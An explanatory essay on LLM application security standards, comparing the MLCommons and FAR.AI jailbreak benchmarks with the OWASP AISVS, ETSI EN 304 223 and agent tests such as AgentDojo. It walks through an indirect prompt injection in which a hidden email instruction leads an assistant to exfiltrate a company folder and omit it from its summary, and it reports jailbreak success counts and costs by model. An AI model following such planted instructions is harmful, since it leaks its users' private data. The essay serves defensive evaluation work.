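# What a universal security standard for LLM applications would require, and why benchmarks alone cannot establish one

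## LLM applications, their attackers, and what a standard is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that handles someone's email. People can attack these products using only ordinary writing, and several organisations now publish what they call security standards against such attacks. Some offer a set of tests that produces a score, some offer a list of safeguards for an assessor to check, and others propose rules for how developers design the product. Whether any of these could serve as a universal standard depends on how the products and attacks work, and on what a standard is supposed to establish.

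### The parts of an LLM application

An email assistant for office staff, for example, might read incoming mail, search company files and send messages in the employee's name. The model is only one part of it. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set out the assistant's job and limits. Data sources, here the inbox and the company's files, supply further text. Tools are functions in ordinary code, such as "search files" or "send message". Filters scan text entering or leaving the model. Permissions determine which folders, mailboxes and addresses the tools can reach, and an assistant acting for an employee may well have all of that employee's access.

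These parts run in a loop. The employee types a request, and the application combines the system prompt, the request and any relevant data into one long text for the model. The model may continue the text with a reply to the employee, or with a line in an agreed format that specifies a tool and its inputs, such as a file search for "autumn budget". In the second case, the application's code recognises the line, runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply to the employee. The model only produces text, and the application's code carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a message. An LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools in this way is an agent.

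### One attack, step by step

Suppose a stranger sends the employee what looks like a routine query about an invoice. Further down, perhaps in white letters on a white background, a paragraph tells the assistant to find the folder on the supplier negotiations, send its contents to a given address, and leave the message out of any summary. The next morning, the employee asks for a summary of the overnight mail, and the application adds the stranger's message to the model's text along with the rest. The model continues the text with a command to search for the folder. The code runs the command, because the assistant is allowed to search files, and adds the folder's contents to the text. The model then writes a command to send them to the address, and the code runs that too before the employee gets her summary. The attack requires no stolen password or malfunctioning code, and it works even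 if the employee never opens the message.

This is a prompt injection, in which the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker planted the text in data that the application reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) set out the indirect form when most people assumed that a model's attacker would be the person typing to it. The paper showed that the attack worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, which then ran on GPT-4. An attacker can also plant the text outside email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

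### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this problem. The developer passes the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. A standard can require parameterised queries, and an assessor can check for them by reading the code.

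An LLM has no equivalent safeguard because, as David C explains, it has no separate channels for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token from a run of text. Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, labelling outside text, and scanning for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures reduce the odds of a successful attack, but that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

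*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides some direct evidence on why the markings fail. Developers usually wrap each stretch of text in tags that name its source (system, user, and so on). The researchers used probes to measure, from a model's internal state, what kind of source the model associates with each token. They put text written in the style of the model's own reasoning inside a user's message. The probes measured it as 64% reasoning despite the user tags, and as 29% after the researchers removed the style. Across 626 jailbreak attempts, the group with the least confusion of this kind succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the most succeeded 90% of the time. Those attempts came from a user and relied on forged reasoning, so the percentages do not carry over to a poisoned email. But the same mechanism, in which a text's style outweighs its label, would work just as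 well for the email attack.

### Jailbreaks are a different problem

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input designed to make the model provide something its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objected to conflating the two in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

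Some organizations also count attacks supplied by the user as prompt injection. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, follows draft wording for the international terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines a jailbreak as a prompt injection that the user supplies. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes input from a legitimate user in its 2026 definition of prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Two products can therefore both claim "resistance to prompt injection" based on quite different tests.

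Willison's narrower usage is more useful for a standard because the defences differ. Safeguards against jailbreaks look for forbidden content, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, which is forbidden whoever asks. The stranger's email contains no forbidden content. The assistant is meant to forward folders, and the only thing wrong with this request is who made it, so a model could refuse every dangerous question in a jailbreak test and still send the folder.

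### A resistant model and a secure application

If the same model ran in a plain chat window with no tools or company files, the employee could paste in the stranger's message and ask for a summary. The model would be as easy to mislead as before, but the worst likely result would be a bad summary. With the file search and the send function restored, the same weakness would leak the company's documents. Security is therefore a property of the whole application. It depends on the model's resistance, measured by how often injected text changes its output, and on what the surrounding code does with that output.

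David C suggests designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. Removing its ability to send messages outside the company would prevent the theft described above without any change to the model, provided the assistant has no other way to send data out.

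Permissions are hard to judge one at a time, though. When Microsoft introduced its own specification for controlling agents, it gave the example of an agent allowed to post to Slack, the workplace chat service. That permission is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

Measurements also show the gap between the two properties. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported tests of agents built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long been superseded. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to mail out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average that combines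 those two is of very little use to someone whose files are at risk, and CAISI warned that a low success rate for data theft was no reason to disregard it.

CAISI also ran each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. The number of tries an attacker gets again depends on the application, and anyone can send an employee another email. If an injection works once in a hundred attempts and the attempts are independent, a hundred emails give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, but repeated attempts can still turn a model's small failure rate into a large one for the product.

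The record of actual incidents is harder to interpret. Practitioners again put prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if practitioners overrate the risk. "Excessive agency", meaning that an application has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so he has a commercial interest in saying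 this, but it is what the email example would suggest.

### Benchmark, standard, conformity assessment, certification

Bicycle helmets can illustrate these four terms. A laboratory that drops twenty helmets from the same height onto the same anvil, and ranks them by the shock that reaches a dummy head, has run a benchmark. The ranking shows which helmet did best but not whether it is good enough. A standard is the published, versioned document that defines good enough by specifying the largest shock allowed, how well the strap must hold and what the label must state. Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a given helmet meets those requirements, for example by testing samples from the factory. Depending on the scheme, the maker, the buyer or an outside laboratory may carry it out. In certification, an independent body attests to the result in a certificate, which it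 can later withdraw.

Organisations in AI security use these words loosely. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a draft jailbreak benchmark and leaves each organisation to set its own target. The research non-profit FAR.AI is more careful. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a benchmark together with a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", and states that meeting that standard does not certify a model as secure.

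The European standards body ETSI keeps requirements and checking in separate documents. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, holds the requirements, and a companion, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance with them. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable requirements at three levels of strictness. The Agent Control Standard is a specification for enforcing rules on agents while they run; it went public in May 2026, as Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, records, and now belongs to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. (Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials and is a different document.)

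### What "universal" could mean

A universality claim is a claim that a standard or score holds across some stated range. People can mean at least five different ranges.

The claim might cover all models. MLCommons reported text results for 39 models and FAR.AI for four. It might cover all applications, from a chatbot without tools to an agent with access to all of a company's files. Helmet standards are narrower, with separate ones for cyclists and motorcyclists. The claim might also cover all languages, but MLCommons lists English-only testing among its draft's limitations, along with single-turn conversations.

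Covering all attackers is harder. FAR.AI based its headline figures on an attacker who makes little effort, and found that for some models, real expertise increased the number of working "universal jailbreaks" about tenfold. ("Universal" has a different sense there, meaning that one attack succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.) Finally, a universal standard has to cover all dates, and a claim to "meet AISVS" means little without a version number. The programme of an OWASP (2026) conference in June described AISVS as more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, while version 1.0 has 191 in 12.

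A standard can easily cover many products if its requirements are general. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. This requirement applies to every product within its scope, but assessors have to work out what counts as withstanding an attack. A benchmark score has the opposite problem, since it is precise but covers only the tests that someone ran.

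| Candidate | Maintainer | What it judges | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark | MLCommons | How far a model's safety score falls under jailbreak attacks | Draft v0.5; v1.0 planned for early 2026 |
| AI Security Leaderboard and Minimal Standard for Safeguards | FAR.AI | How well a model's safeguards withstand known kinds of jailbreak, and the cost of finding one that works | v1.0, July 2026 |
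| AISVS | OWASP | Whether an AI application meets a list of testable requirements | v1.0 is the current version |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Whether those who build and run AI systems meet baseline requirements | V2.1.1, December 2025 |
| Agent Control Standard | OWASP GenAI Security Project | How an agent platform lets outside rules control an agent's actions as it runs | v0.1.0, May 2026 |

Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether a fixed set of tests can measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the defence. They also disagree about whether one standard can cover every application, when the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Other points of dispute are how long a result stays valid once the developer changes the model or attackers find a new method, and who should maintain the standard and check that products comply.

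## The case for a shared benchmark as the standard

Someone choosing between two email assistants has little information beyond the suppliers' own claims. AI developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, a practice *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes, and compare a new model with their own previous one. That comparison can show that a model has improved, but not which supplier's product is harder to attack, because each supplier chose its own attacks and its own definition of success.

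A shared benchmark would take that choice away from the supplier. An outside body would run the same attacks on every product and count the successes in the same way. A buyer could write a minimum score into a contract, and a regulator could ask for the test records instead of the supplier's assurance. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum bar a condition of public procurement and use the results to decide which models and dangers to spend their limited testing budgets on.

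Benchmarks also measure how well safeguards work, which a checklist does not. Two products can both meet a requirement for an input filter even if one filter stops far more attacks than the other. Requiring a minimum score on a specific version of a specific test would also define how much resistance is enough, which ETSI leaves to its assessors.

A shared benchmark could also give companies more incentive to improve security. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025), which introduced the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, argues that a company that fixes jailbreaks quickly cannot prove this to customers, and so has little reason to keep investing in better defences. FAR.AI adds that a terrorist refused by one model can try another. The public's exposure therefore depends on the weakest model within reach, which nobody can identify without testing all the models in the same way.

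### How MLCommons turns prompts into a grade

The jailbreak benchmark reuses AILuminate, MLCommons' earlier safety benchmark, which measures how often a system gives harmful answers when asked for them directly. The test starts from 1,200 AILuminate prompts, called seed prompts, that cover twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The tester sends each seed prompt to the system unaltered, and a second language model, the grader, marks each response safe or unsafe. The share of safe responses is the system's baseline score.

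Next, software rewrites every seed prompt with each of a set of known jailbreak tactics. Some tactics set the request inside a fictional scene, and others encode or translate it. The tester sends the rewritten prompts to the same system, and the grader reads each response alongside the original seed prompt to judge whether the system answered the original request. The score under attack is the share of responses to the rewritten prompts that are safe.

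MLCommons keeps the tactics secret, along with the papers they came from. Publishing them would help attackers and let suppliers train their models for the test, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tactics are a fair sample of what real attackers do.

The last step converts each score into one of five grades. An Excellent system gives unsafe responses at most 0.1% of the time. The other four grades depend on a reference system, a small open model that performs well at ordinary tasks. If the reference gave unsafe responses 10% of the time, a system with a rate of 5% or less would earn Very Good, one between 5% and 15% Good, one from 15% to just under 30% Fair, and one at 30% or more Poor.

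A Good grade therefore means a system is about as safe as a competitive chatbot of its day. It does not establish whether the system is safe enough for a hospital or a bank. If MLCommons later picked a better reference, the same product could drop a grade without having changed.

### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark's headline number is the Resilience Gap, which is the baseline score minus the score under attack:

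Resilience Gap = share of safe responses at baseline − share of safe responses under attack

Subtracting a system's score under attack from its score without attack separates two weaknesses that a single score would combine. A system may do badly under attack because it answers harmful requests even when they are undisguised, or because it stops refusing them when someone disguises them. A large gap suggests the second weakness, which needs different repairs from the first.

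The gap between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under attack can mislead buyers, because a system that already answers many harmful requests has less safety to lose. Suppose one assistant falls from 95% safe to 75% under attack, a gap of 20 points, and another falls from 70% to 60%, a gap of 10. The first gives 25 unsafe responses per hundred attacks and the second gives 40, so a buyer who preferred the smaller gap would choose the more dangerous product.

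The same thing happens in MLCommons' own data. Of the twelve hazards, sexual content had by far the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest score under attack, at 52.9%. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, but scored 63.2% under attack, higher than eight of the other hazards. Goel and colleagues report both underlying scores as well as the gap, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake. But they also suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard before release. With a 15-point limit, an organisation would block the safer of the two assistants above and release the other. A buyer needs a minimum score under attack, and can use the gap to help diagnose what went wrong.

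### What the draft found, and how far to trust it

Goel and colleagues ran the text test on 39 systems, all open-weight models that anyone can download and run. On average, 79.9% of responses were safe at baseline and 60.1% were safe under attack. All 39 systems scored lower under attack. Thirty-five dropped at least one grade, including five that went from Good to Poor, and none earned better than Good. In a smaller trial with images as well as text, five systems averaged 83.3% at baseline and 58.0% under attack.

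These results support testing for attacks separately, because systems with respectable safety grades had little protection against them. But the results don't help buyers, because MLCommons does not name systems while a benchmark is in development. Nobody outside can tell which five fell from Good to Poor.

The scores also depend heavily on which tactics MLCommons included. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, although a few did most of the damage and the weakest had almost no effect. If a test had twenty tactics, two that succeed 60% of the time and eighteen that succeed 5% of the time, the system would score 89.5% safe. If the testers dropped nine of the weak tactics, the same system would score 85%. A real attacker would use a tactic that works 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

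The grader is another problem. MLCommons tested it on 921 items that had known answers and were rewritten with the attack tactics. It marked 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe. The other four candidate graders MLCommons tried were worse overall, and one missed 85% of the unsafe responses.

Errors of that size matter a great deal to the gap. If those rates held throughout the test, and s is the true share of safe responses under attack, the measured share would be

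0.703 × s + 0.171 × (1 − s)

A system that never gave an unsafe response would score only about 70%. One that was actually safe 81% of the time would score about 60%, the average MLCommons reported. A good part of the 20-point drop could therefore come from a grader that works poorly on odd, rewritten prompts, though this arithmetic doesn't show that the whole drop is an illusion, because the grader must make some mistakes at baseline too.

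Goel and colleagues reply that much of the grader's noise cancels out, because each system's grade is relative to a reference scored by the same grader. That argument is reasonable for ranking systems against each other, provided the grader errs about equally on all of them. MLCommons itself advises against using the draft for high-stakes decisions because of the grader's error rates.

### The February 2026 revision

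MLCommons published version 0.7 in February 2026 without any scores, and its announcement said ["This is not a Benchmark release"]. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had yet measured how reliable the grader was on each type of attack. An overall accuracy figure could hide a type on which the grader failed badly, and they thought publishing new comparisons could mislead people.

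The paper also criticises how earlier benchmarks, including version 0.5, chose their attacks. Testers tended to collect well-known jailbreaks, especially role-play, and neglect less famous methods that work differently. They sorted prompts into loosely defined categories, so one prompt could fit several categories and two laboratories could test quite different things under the same category. When a score rose from one year to the next, it was hard to tell whether the systems had improved or the attacks had changed.

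Maple and colleagues propose classifying attacks by how the prompt works on the model. Their scheme has four main branches, covering small changes in wording, encodings, open attempts to override the rules, and tricks of arrangement within a prompt. Written rules assign each prompt to exactly one category at the end of a branch. Future versions of the benchmark would sample from every branch and report results for each, so an auditor could see what the test covered and why. MLCommons presents this as groundwork for a benchmark that a company could defend to a regulator.

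The scheme stays tidy by leaving out prompts that mix several techniques with no dominant one, even though attackers often combine techniques. It also excludes multi-turn conversations, attacks in several languages, tampering with a model's training, and indirect prompt injection through retrieved documents, uploaded files or tool output. It doesn't cover the stranger's email about an invoice, so a top grade would be no evidence that an assistant could resist that attack.

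MLCommons had planned version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft.

### FAR.AI's minimum bar

FAR.AI took a narrower subject and named the models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) set out FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. The standard covers only help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It requires developers to deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks from reliably extracting such help.

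The list has 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of framing the harmful request. Another 21 are additions that make a model more likely to comply, such as a false claim of authority. Seventeen disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and six are scripted follow-up messages. Software combines them into complete attacks, with more than 100 million permitted combinations.

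FAR.AI tested 1,500 of these combinations. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built the other 500 by hand. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of the five domains. If a combination succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that round, on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of those 72 requests (75%).

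| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spend per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's advantage is larger than the counts show, because the expert's pool was half the size. About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The random result therefore greatly understates the danger from a skilled attacker.

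Random search did find the same weak spots as the experts, however. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks rose and fell together closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search also suits a standard test because another laboratory could repeat it and expect a similar count, whereas a different expert would build a different pool. This cheap, repeatable method seems adequate for ranking weak models, but not for estimating how easily a skilled person could break them.

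Developers can also use the results by domain to find weaknesses in their defences. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When FAR.AI sent undisguised requests, both companies' systems blocked at least 80% of those on biology before the model wrote anything. Gemini's system blocked almost none in the other domains, which is where the jailbreaks worked. This blocking cannot fully explain the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol's system rarely blocked requests about chemistry or explosives at that stage and the model still resisted. But the pattern fits FAR.AI's claim that developers could fix these weaknesses with defences that they or their competitors already run.

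### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages: the money that FAR.AI spent on the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first that works. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × number of combinations tried × attempts per combination

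The cost model includes a first screening of eight attempts and a check of about a hundred attempts to confirm that a promising jailbreak is reliable. It also adjusts for near-copies, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost.

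FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives a lower bound on the cost instead. It is 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker searching in this way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. That is far more than $58, but not a large sum for a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

### Failing proves more than passing

FAR.AI is cautious about what passing shows, but it claims more firmly that a model that fails lacks the best safeguards available. Failing is more conclusive because a single working attack proves a weakness, whereas an untried attack might still work however many others have failed.

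Grading errors do little to weaken the claim about failure. FAR.AI's automated graders agreed with human judges on 89% of 600 responses, and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, an ineffective jailbreak would get one or two false successes in 72 requests, far fewer than the 54 it would need. But while the graders checked that a response was specific and relevant, nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so a failure shows that the attack got past the safeguards but not how much the attacker gained.

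Passing the test is much weaker evidence. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. In a pool of 100 million, that still allows up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The Minimal Standard requires safeguards that leave no easily discovered jailbreak, so the test can show that a model violates the standard but not that it complies.

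Some successful jailbreaks may also have gone uncounted. The graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human judges identified, all of which came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier version of Grok. The judges found none in the samples from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the graders' miss rate for those models is unknown. The 75% threshold excludes a jailbreak that always works on one narrow subject but on nothing else in its domain, even though that might be all a particular attacker wants. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it says can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

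The test can still be useful as part of a standard. A government could reasonably refuse to buy a model if random search finds universal jailbreaks for it at $58 each. The benchmark would exclude bad products, but the government would need other evidence before calling the rest secure.

### Testing agents

Neither benchmark counts how often a system refuses legitimate requests, which limits their use even for excluding products. A model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on the chemical part of FAR.AI's test but would be useless to a chemistry teacher. Goel and colleagues note that a confusing attack can even raise a system's score if the system doesn't understand the request and gives a harmless reply.

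They also test the wrong thing for an email assistant. FAR.AI sent its prompts directly to each company's model and gave the model no tools. MLCommons has a separate group working on a standard for agents, according to its publication *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, deals with both problems. It gives an agent a simulated workplace, with an inbox, files and working tools, and a legitimate task such as summarising the day's messages. It then plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent will read. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the workplace to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, so the test doesn't rely on a language model to grade the result.

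AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, how many it completes properly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An assistant that ignored all incoming mail would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would fail at nearly every task involving mail. If a defence stopped most attacks by making the assistant half as useful, the results would show that loss too. The buyer can then decide whether the protection is worth the lost work, which they cannot do with a jailbreak score.

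The drawback is that a result depends on the model, instructions, tools and simulated data together, so if one agent does better than another, the cause could be any of them. The b3 benchmark, which the security company Lakera introduced in 2025, isolates the model. It freezes an agent just before one call to the model and supplies everything the model would see, including the attacker's text. The tester scores only what the model produces next. For the email assistant, the test might start when the stranger's message is already in the text and the model is about to write either a summary or a command to search for the folder.

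This lets researchers compare many models on the same attack without building a full agent for each. It also means that b3 cannot show what happens after an attack changes the model's output. If the model writes the command to send the files, b3 counts the attack as successful, even if the real application's code would have blocked sending anything outside the company.

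## The case for a list of controls that an assessor checks

An assessor who reads the email assistant's code can settle the question that b3 leaves open. If the send function rejects every address outside the company, it will reject the attacker's address no matter what the message says. The assessor has to find the rule, confirm that the assistant has no other way to send data out, and try a few outside addresses. A prompt test cannot give as firm an answer, because an untested prompt might still succeed.

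The main argument for judging an application by a list of controls is that the assessor looks at what the developer built instead of inferring it from a sample of the model's replies. When a control is missing, the developer also knows what to fix, whereas a poor benchmark score could come from the model, the system prompt, the filters or the test itself.

Prompt tests miss some parts of an application. If no test prompt involves the payroll folder, the results won't show that the assistant can open it. An assistant that records all its actions can also give the same replies as one that records none, so the company may not discover that records are missing until it tries to investigate a theft.

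The supply chain is harder still to test with prompts. Suppose someone has swapped the assistant's model file for a doctored copy that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in an email. A tester would have to guess the phrase. ETSI requires developers who pass model components to others to publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the component's file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so an assessor can compute the hash of the company's copy and compare it with the published one. This catches a swapped file but not a model that was compromised before its developer published it, so ETSI also requires developers to document where they obtained public training data.

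Ordinary software security already relies on lists like this. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) covers conventional applications, and Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes how architects, developers and reviewers have used it for years while a product is still being developed. A developer can read a requirement to limit file access before writing any code, when it is easiest to follow, but can't run a benchmark until there is a system to test.

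### What AISVS contains

OWASP modelled AISVS on the older standard. Four of its twelve chapters cover training data, changes to the model over its life, the model supply chain, and the infrastructure it runs on. Another four cover access control, input checks, the model's behaviour and outputs, and stores of text that an application searches or uses as memory. The remaining chapters cover agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools and data), adversarial robustness, and monitoring.

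The list covers only controls specific to AI. According to a draft of its *Preface*, ASVS covers matters such as SQL injection, and organisations should apply both standards. An email assistant that passed every AISVS requirement could therefore still have an ordinary security flaw in its login page.

OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for systems such as critical infrastructure, which are likely to face more capable attackers. The email assistant reads personal correspondence, so it belongs at Level 2 or above.

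In a pre-release draft of the agent chapter, *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, the requirements become stricter at each level. At Level 1, the software running an agent must enforce limits on each run, such as its duration and spending. At Level 2, the software must also add up spending across a chain of requests and halt the chain when it passes the limit. At Level 3, security tests must cover runaway loops and partial failures, and confirm that the agent stops safely.

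Each requirement follows the pattern "Verify that ...", so the assessor has a statement to confirm or reject. OWASP also maintains a research wiki that lists, for each requirement, the attacks it is meant to counter, the audit steps and evidence, and any known gaps, such as immature tools. This detail matters because the requirements are short and some are much harder to check than others.

### What would count as evidence

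One of the agent requirements in version 1.0 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A credential here is a secret, such as a digital key, that the assistant uses to prove to the mail server that it may connect. Replacing the key regularly limits how long a stolen copy works. A company could satisfy an assessor with a written schedule, records showing that it replaced the keys on time, and a demonstration that an old key no longer works.

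That requirement is very clear, but it would not stop the attack in the stranger's email. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the assistant uses its own valid key to fetch and send the folder.

Adversarial robustness is harder to verify. A pre-release draft of that chapter, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, requires an assessor to verify that "refusal and safe-completion guardrails are enforced" against forbidden categories of content. The company could produce its list of categories and show that the safeguards run on every route to the model, including routes that bypass the chat window. The assessor would then want to see attempts to obtain forbidden content, and the results would be a rate, not a yes or no. The requirement sets no acceptable rate, so the assessor ends up running a small jailbreak benchmark and choosing the pass mark.

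ETSI's monitoring requirement is that "System Operators shall log system and user actions", but it does not list the fields to record. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the input, any warning signals, the model version, the output and whatever a filter blocked, and storing the logs so that later tampering can be detected.

An assessor could test the logging by sending the assistant an email with a harmless planted instruction, then asking the company's staff to reconstruct what happened from the logs alone. They should be able to identify the email, the search it led to, the files the assistant opened and the address it tried to reach. If the logs hold only the employee's request and the finished summary, the staff will not be able to trace these steps.

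### How the Top 10 differs

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is better known than AISVS, but it only ranks risks, whereas AISVS lists controls that reduce them. A product therefore cannot comply with the Top 10. If a supplier advertises that its assistant "meets the OWASP Top 10", the buyer learns that the supplier has considered ten risks, but not what it did about them.

Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the list. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, its founder, Steve Wilson, said the 2025 edition captured what practitioners were seeing. For 2026, he said, the project tested their expertise against thousands of real incidents and used the evidence to refine the ranking.

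The incident data adjusted the experts' ranking but did not replace it. Prompt injection stayed first despite having few recorded incidents, so the experts' view must have prevailed where the two conflicted. A risk's position is therefore a considered judgement about LLM applications in general, not an estimate of how often a particular product will be attacked. A company with limited time can reasonably use the ranking to decide where to start in AISVS. For the email assistant, the entry on excessive agency points to the chapters on access control and agents.

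### What ETSI requires, and of whom

EN 304 223 covers more than AISVS, but in less technical detail. Its 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, when the organisation has to delete data and models securely. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Some concern the organisation more than the product, such as those on training staff, publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and preparing a plan for incidents. ETSI gives examples of how to implement the provisions in a separate document, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

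In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation that an organisation can decline and still conform. Forty-nine of the 72 provisions contain a "shall", and the other 23 contain only a "should". Recommendations make up four of the five provisions on human oversight and three of the four on monitoring, two areas that matter for the email assistant. The company operating the assistant must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that it analyse them. The company could record the theft of the folder in full, never read the logs, and still meet the logging requirement. Developers must test a system's security before release, but ETSI only recommends that the testers be independent.

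Some of the mandatory requirements also give operators wide discretion. Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they identify, but may consider cost and their own risk tolerance. Two companies could install the same assistant, identify the same risk, respond quite differently and both conform.

ETSI defines who is responsible more precisely than a benchmark does. The supplier that builds the email assistant is a Developer, and the company that installs it is a System Operator. Whoever controls access to the company's files is a Data Custodian, and the employee is an End-user. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

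The division is useful because an attack can succeed through a combination of decisions by different parties. A supplier might offer an assistant that works with narrow permissions, but the company might give it access to everything because that is quicker to set up. ETSI makes both responsible for granting only the permissions the assistant needs to function, and for assessing the risks of those permissions.

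ETSI also requires a Developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell the System Operator, which must then tell the End-users. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, a supplier of email assistants would have to keep giving this warning for as long as it sells them. The warning might make employees more careful about which emails they ask the assistant to summarise, but it would not stop the assistant from following instructions in an email they never opened.

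### Turning provisions into checks

The companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to guide assessors in evaluating AI systems against these provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

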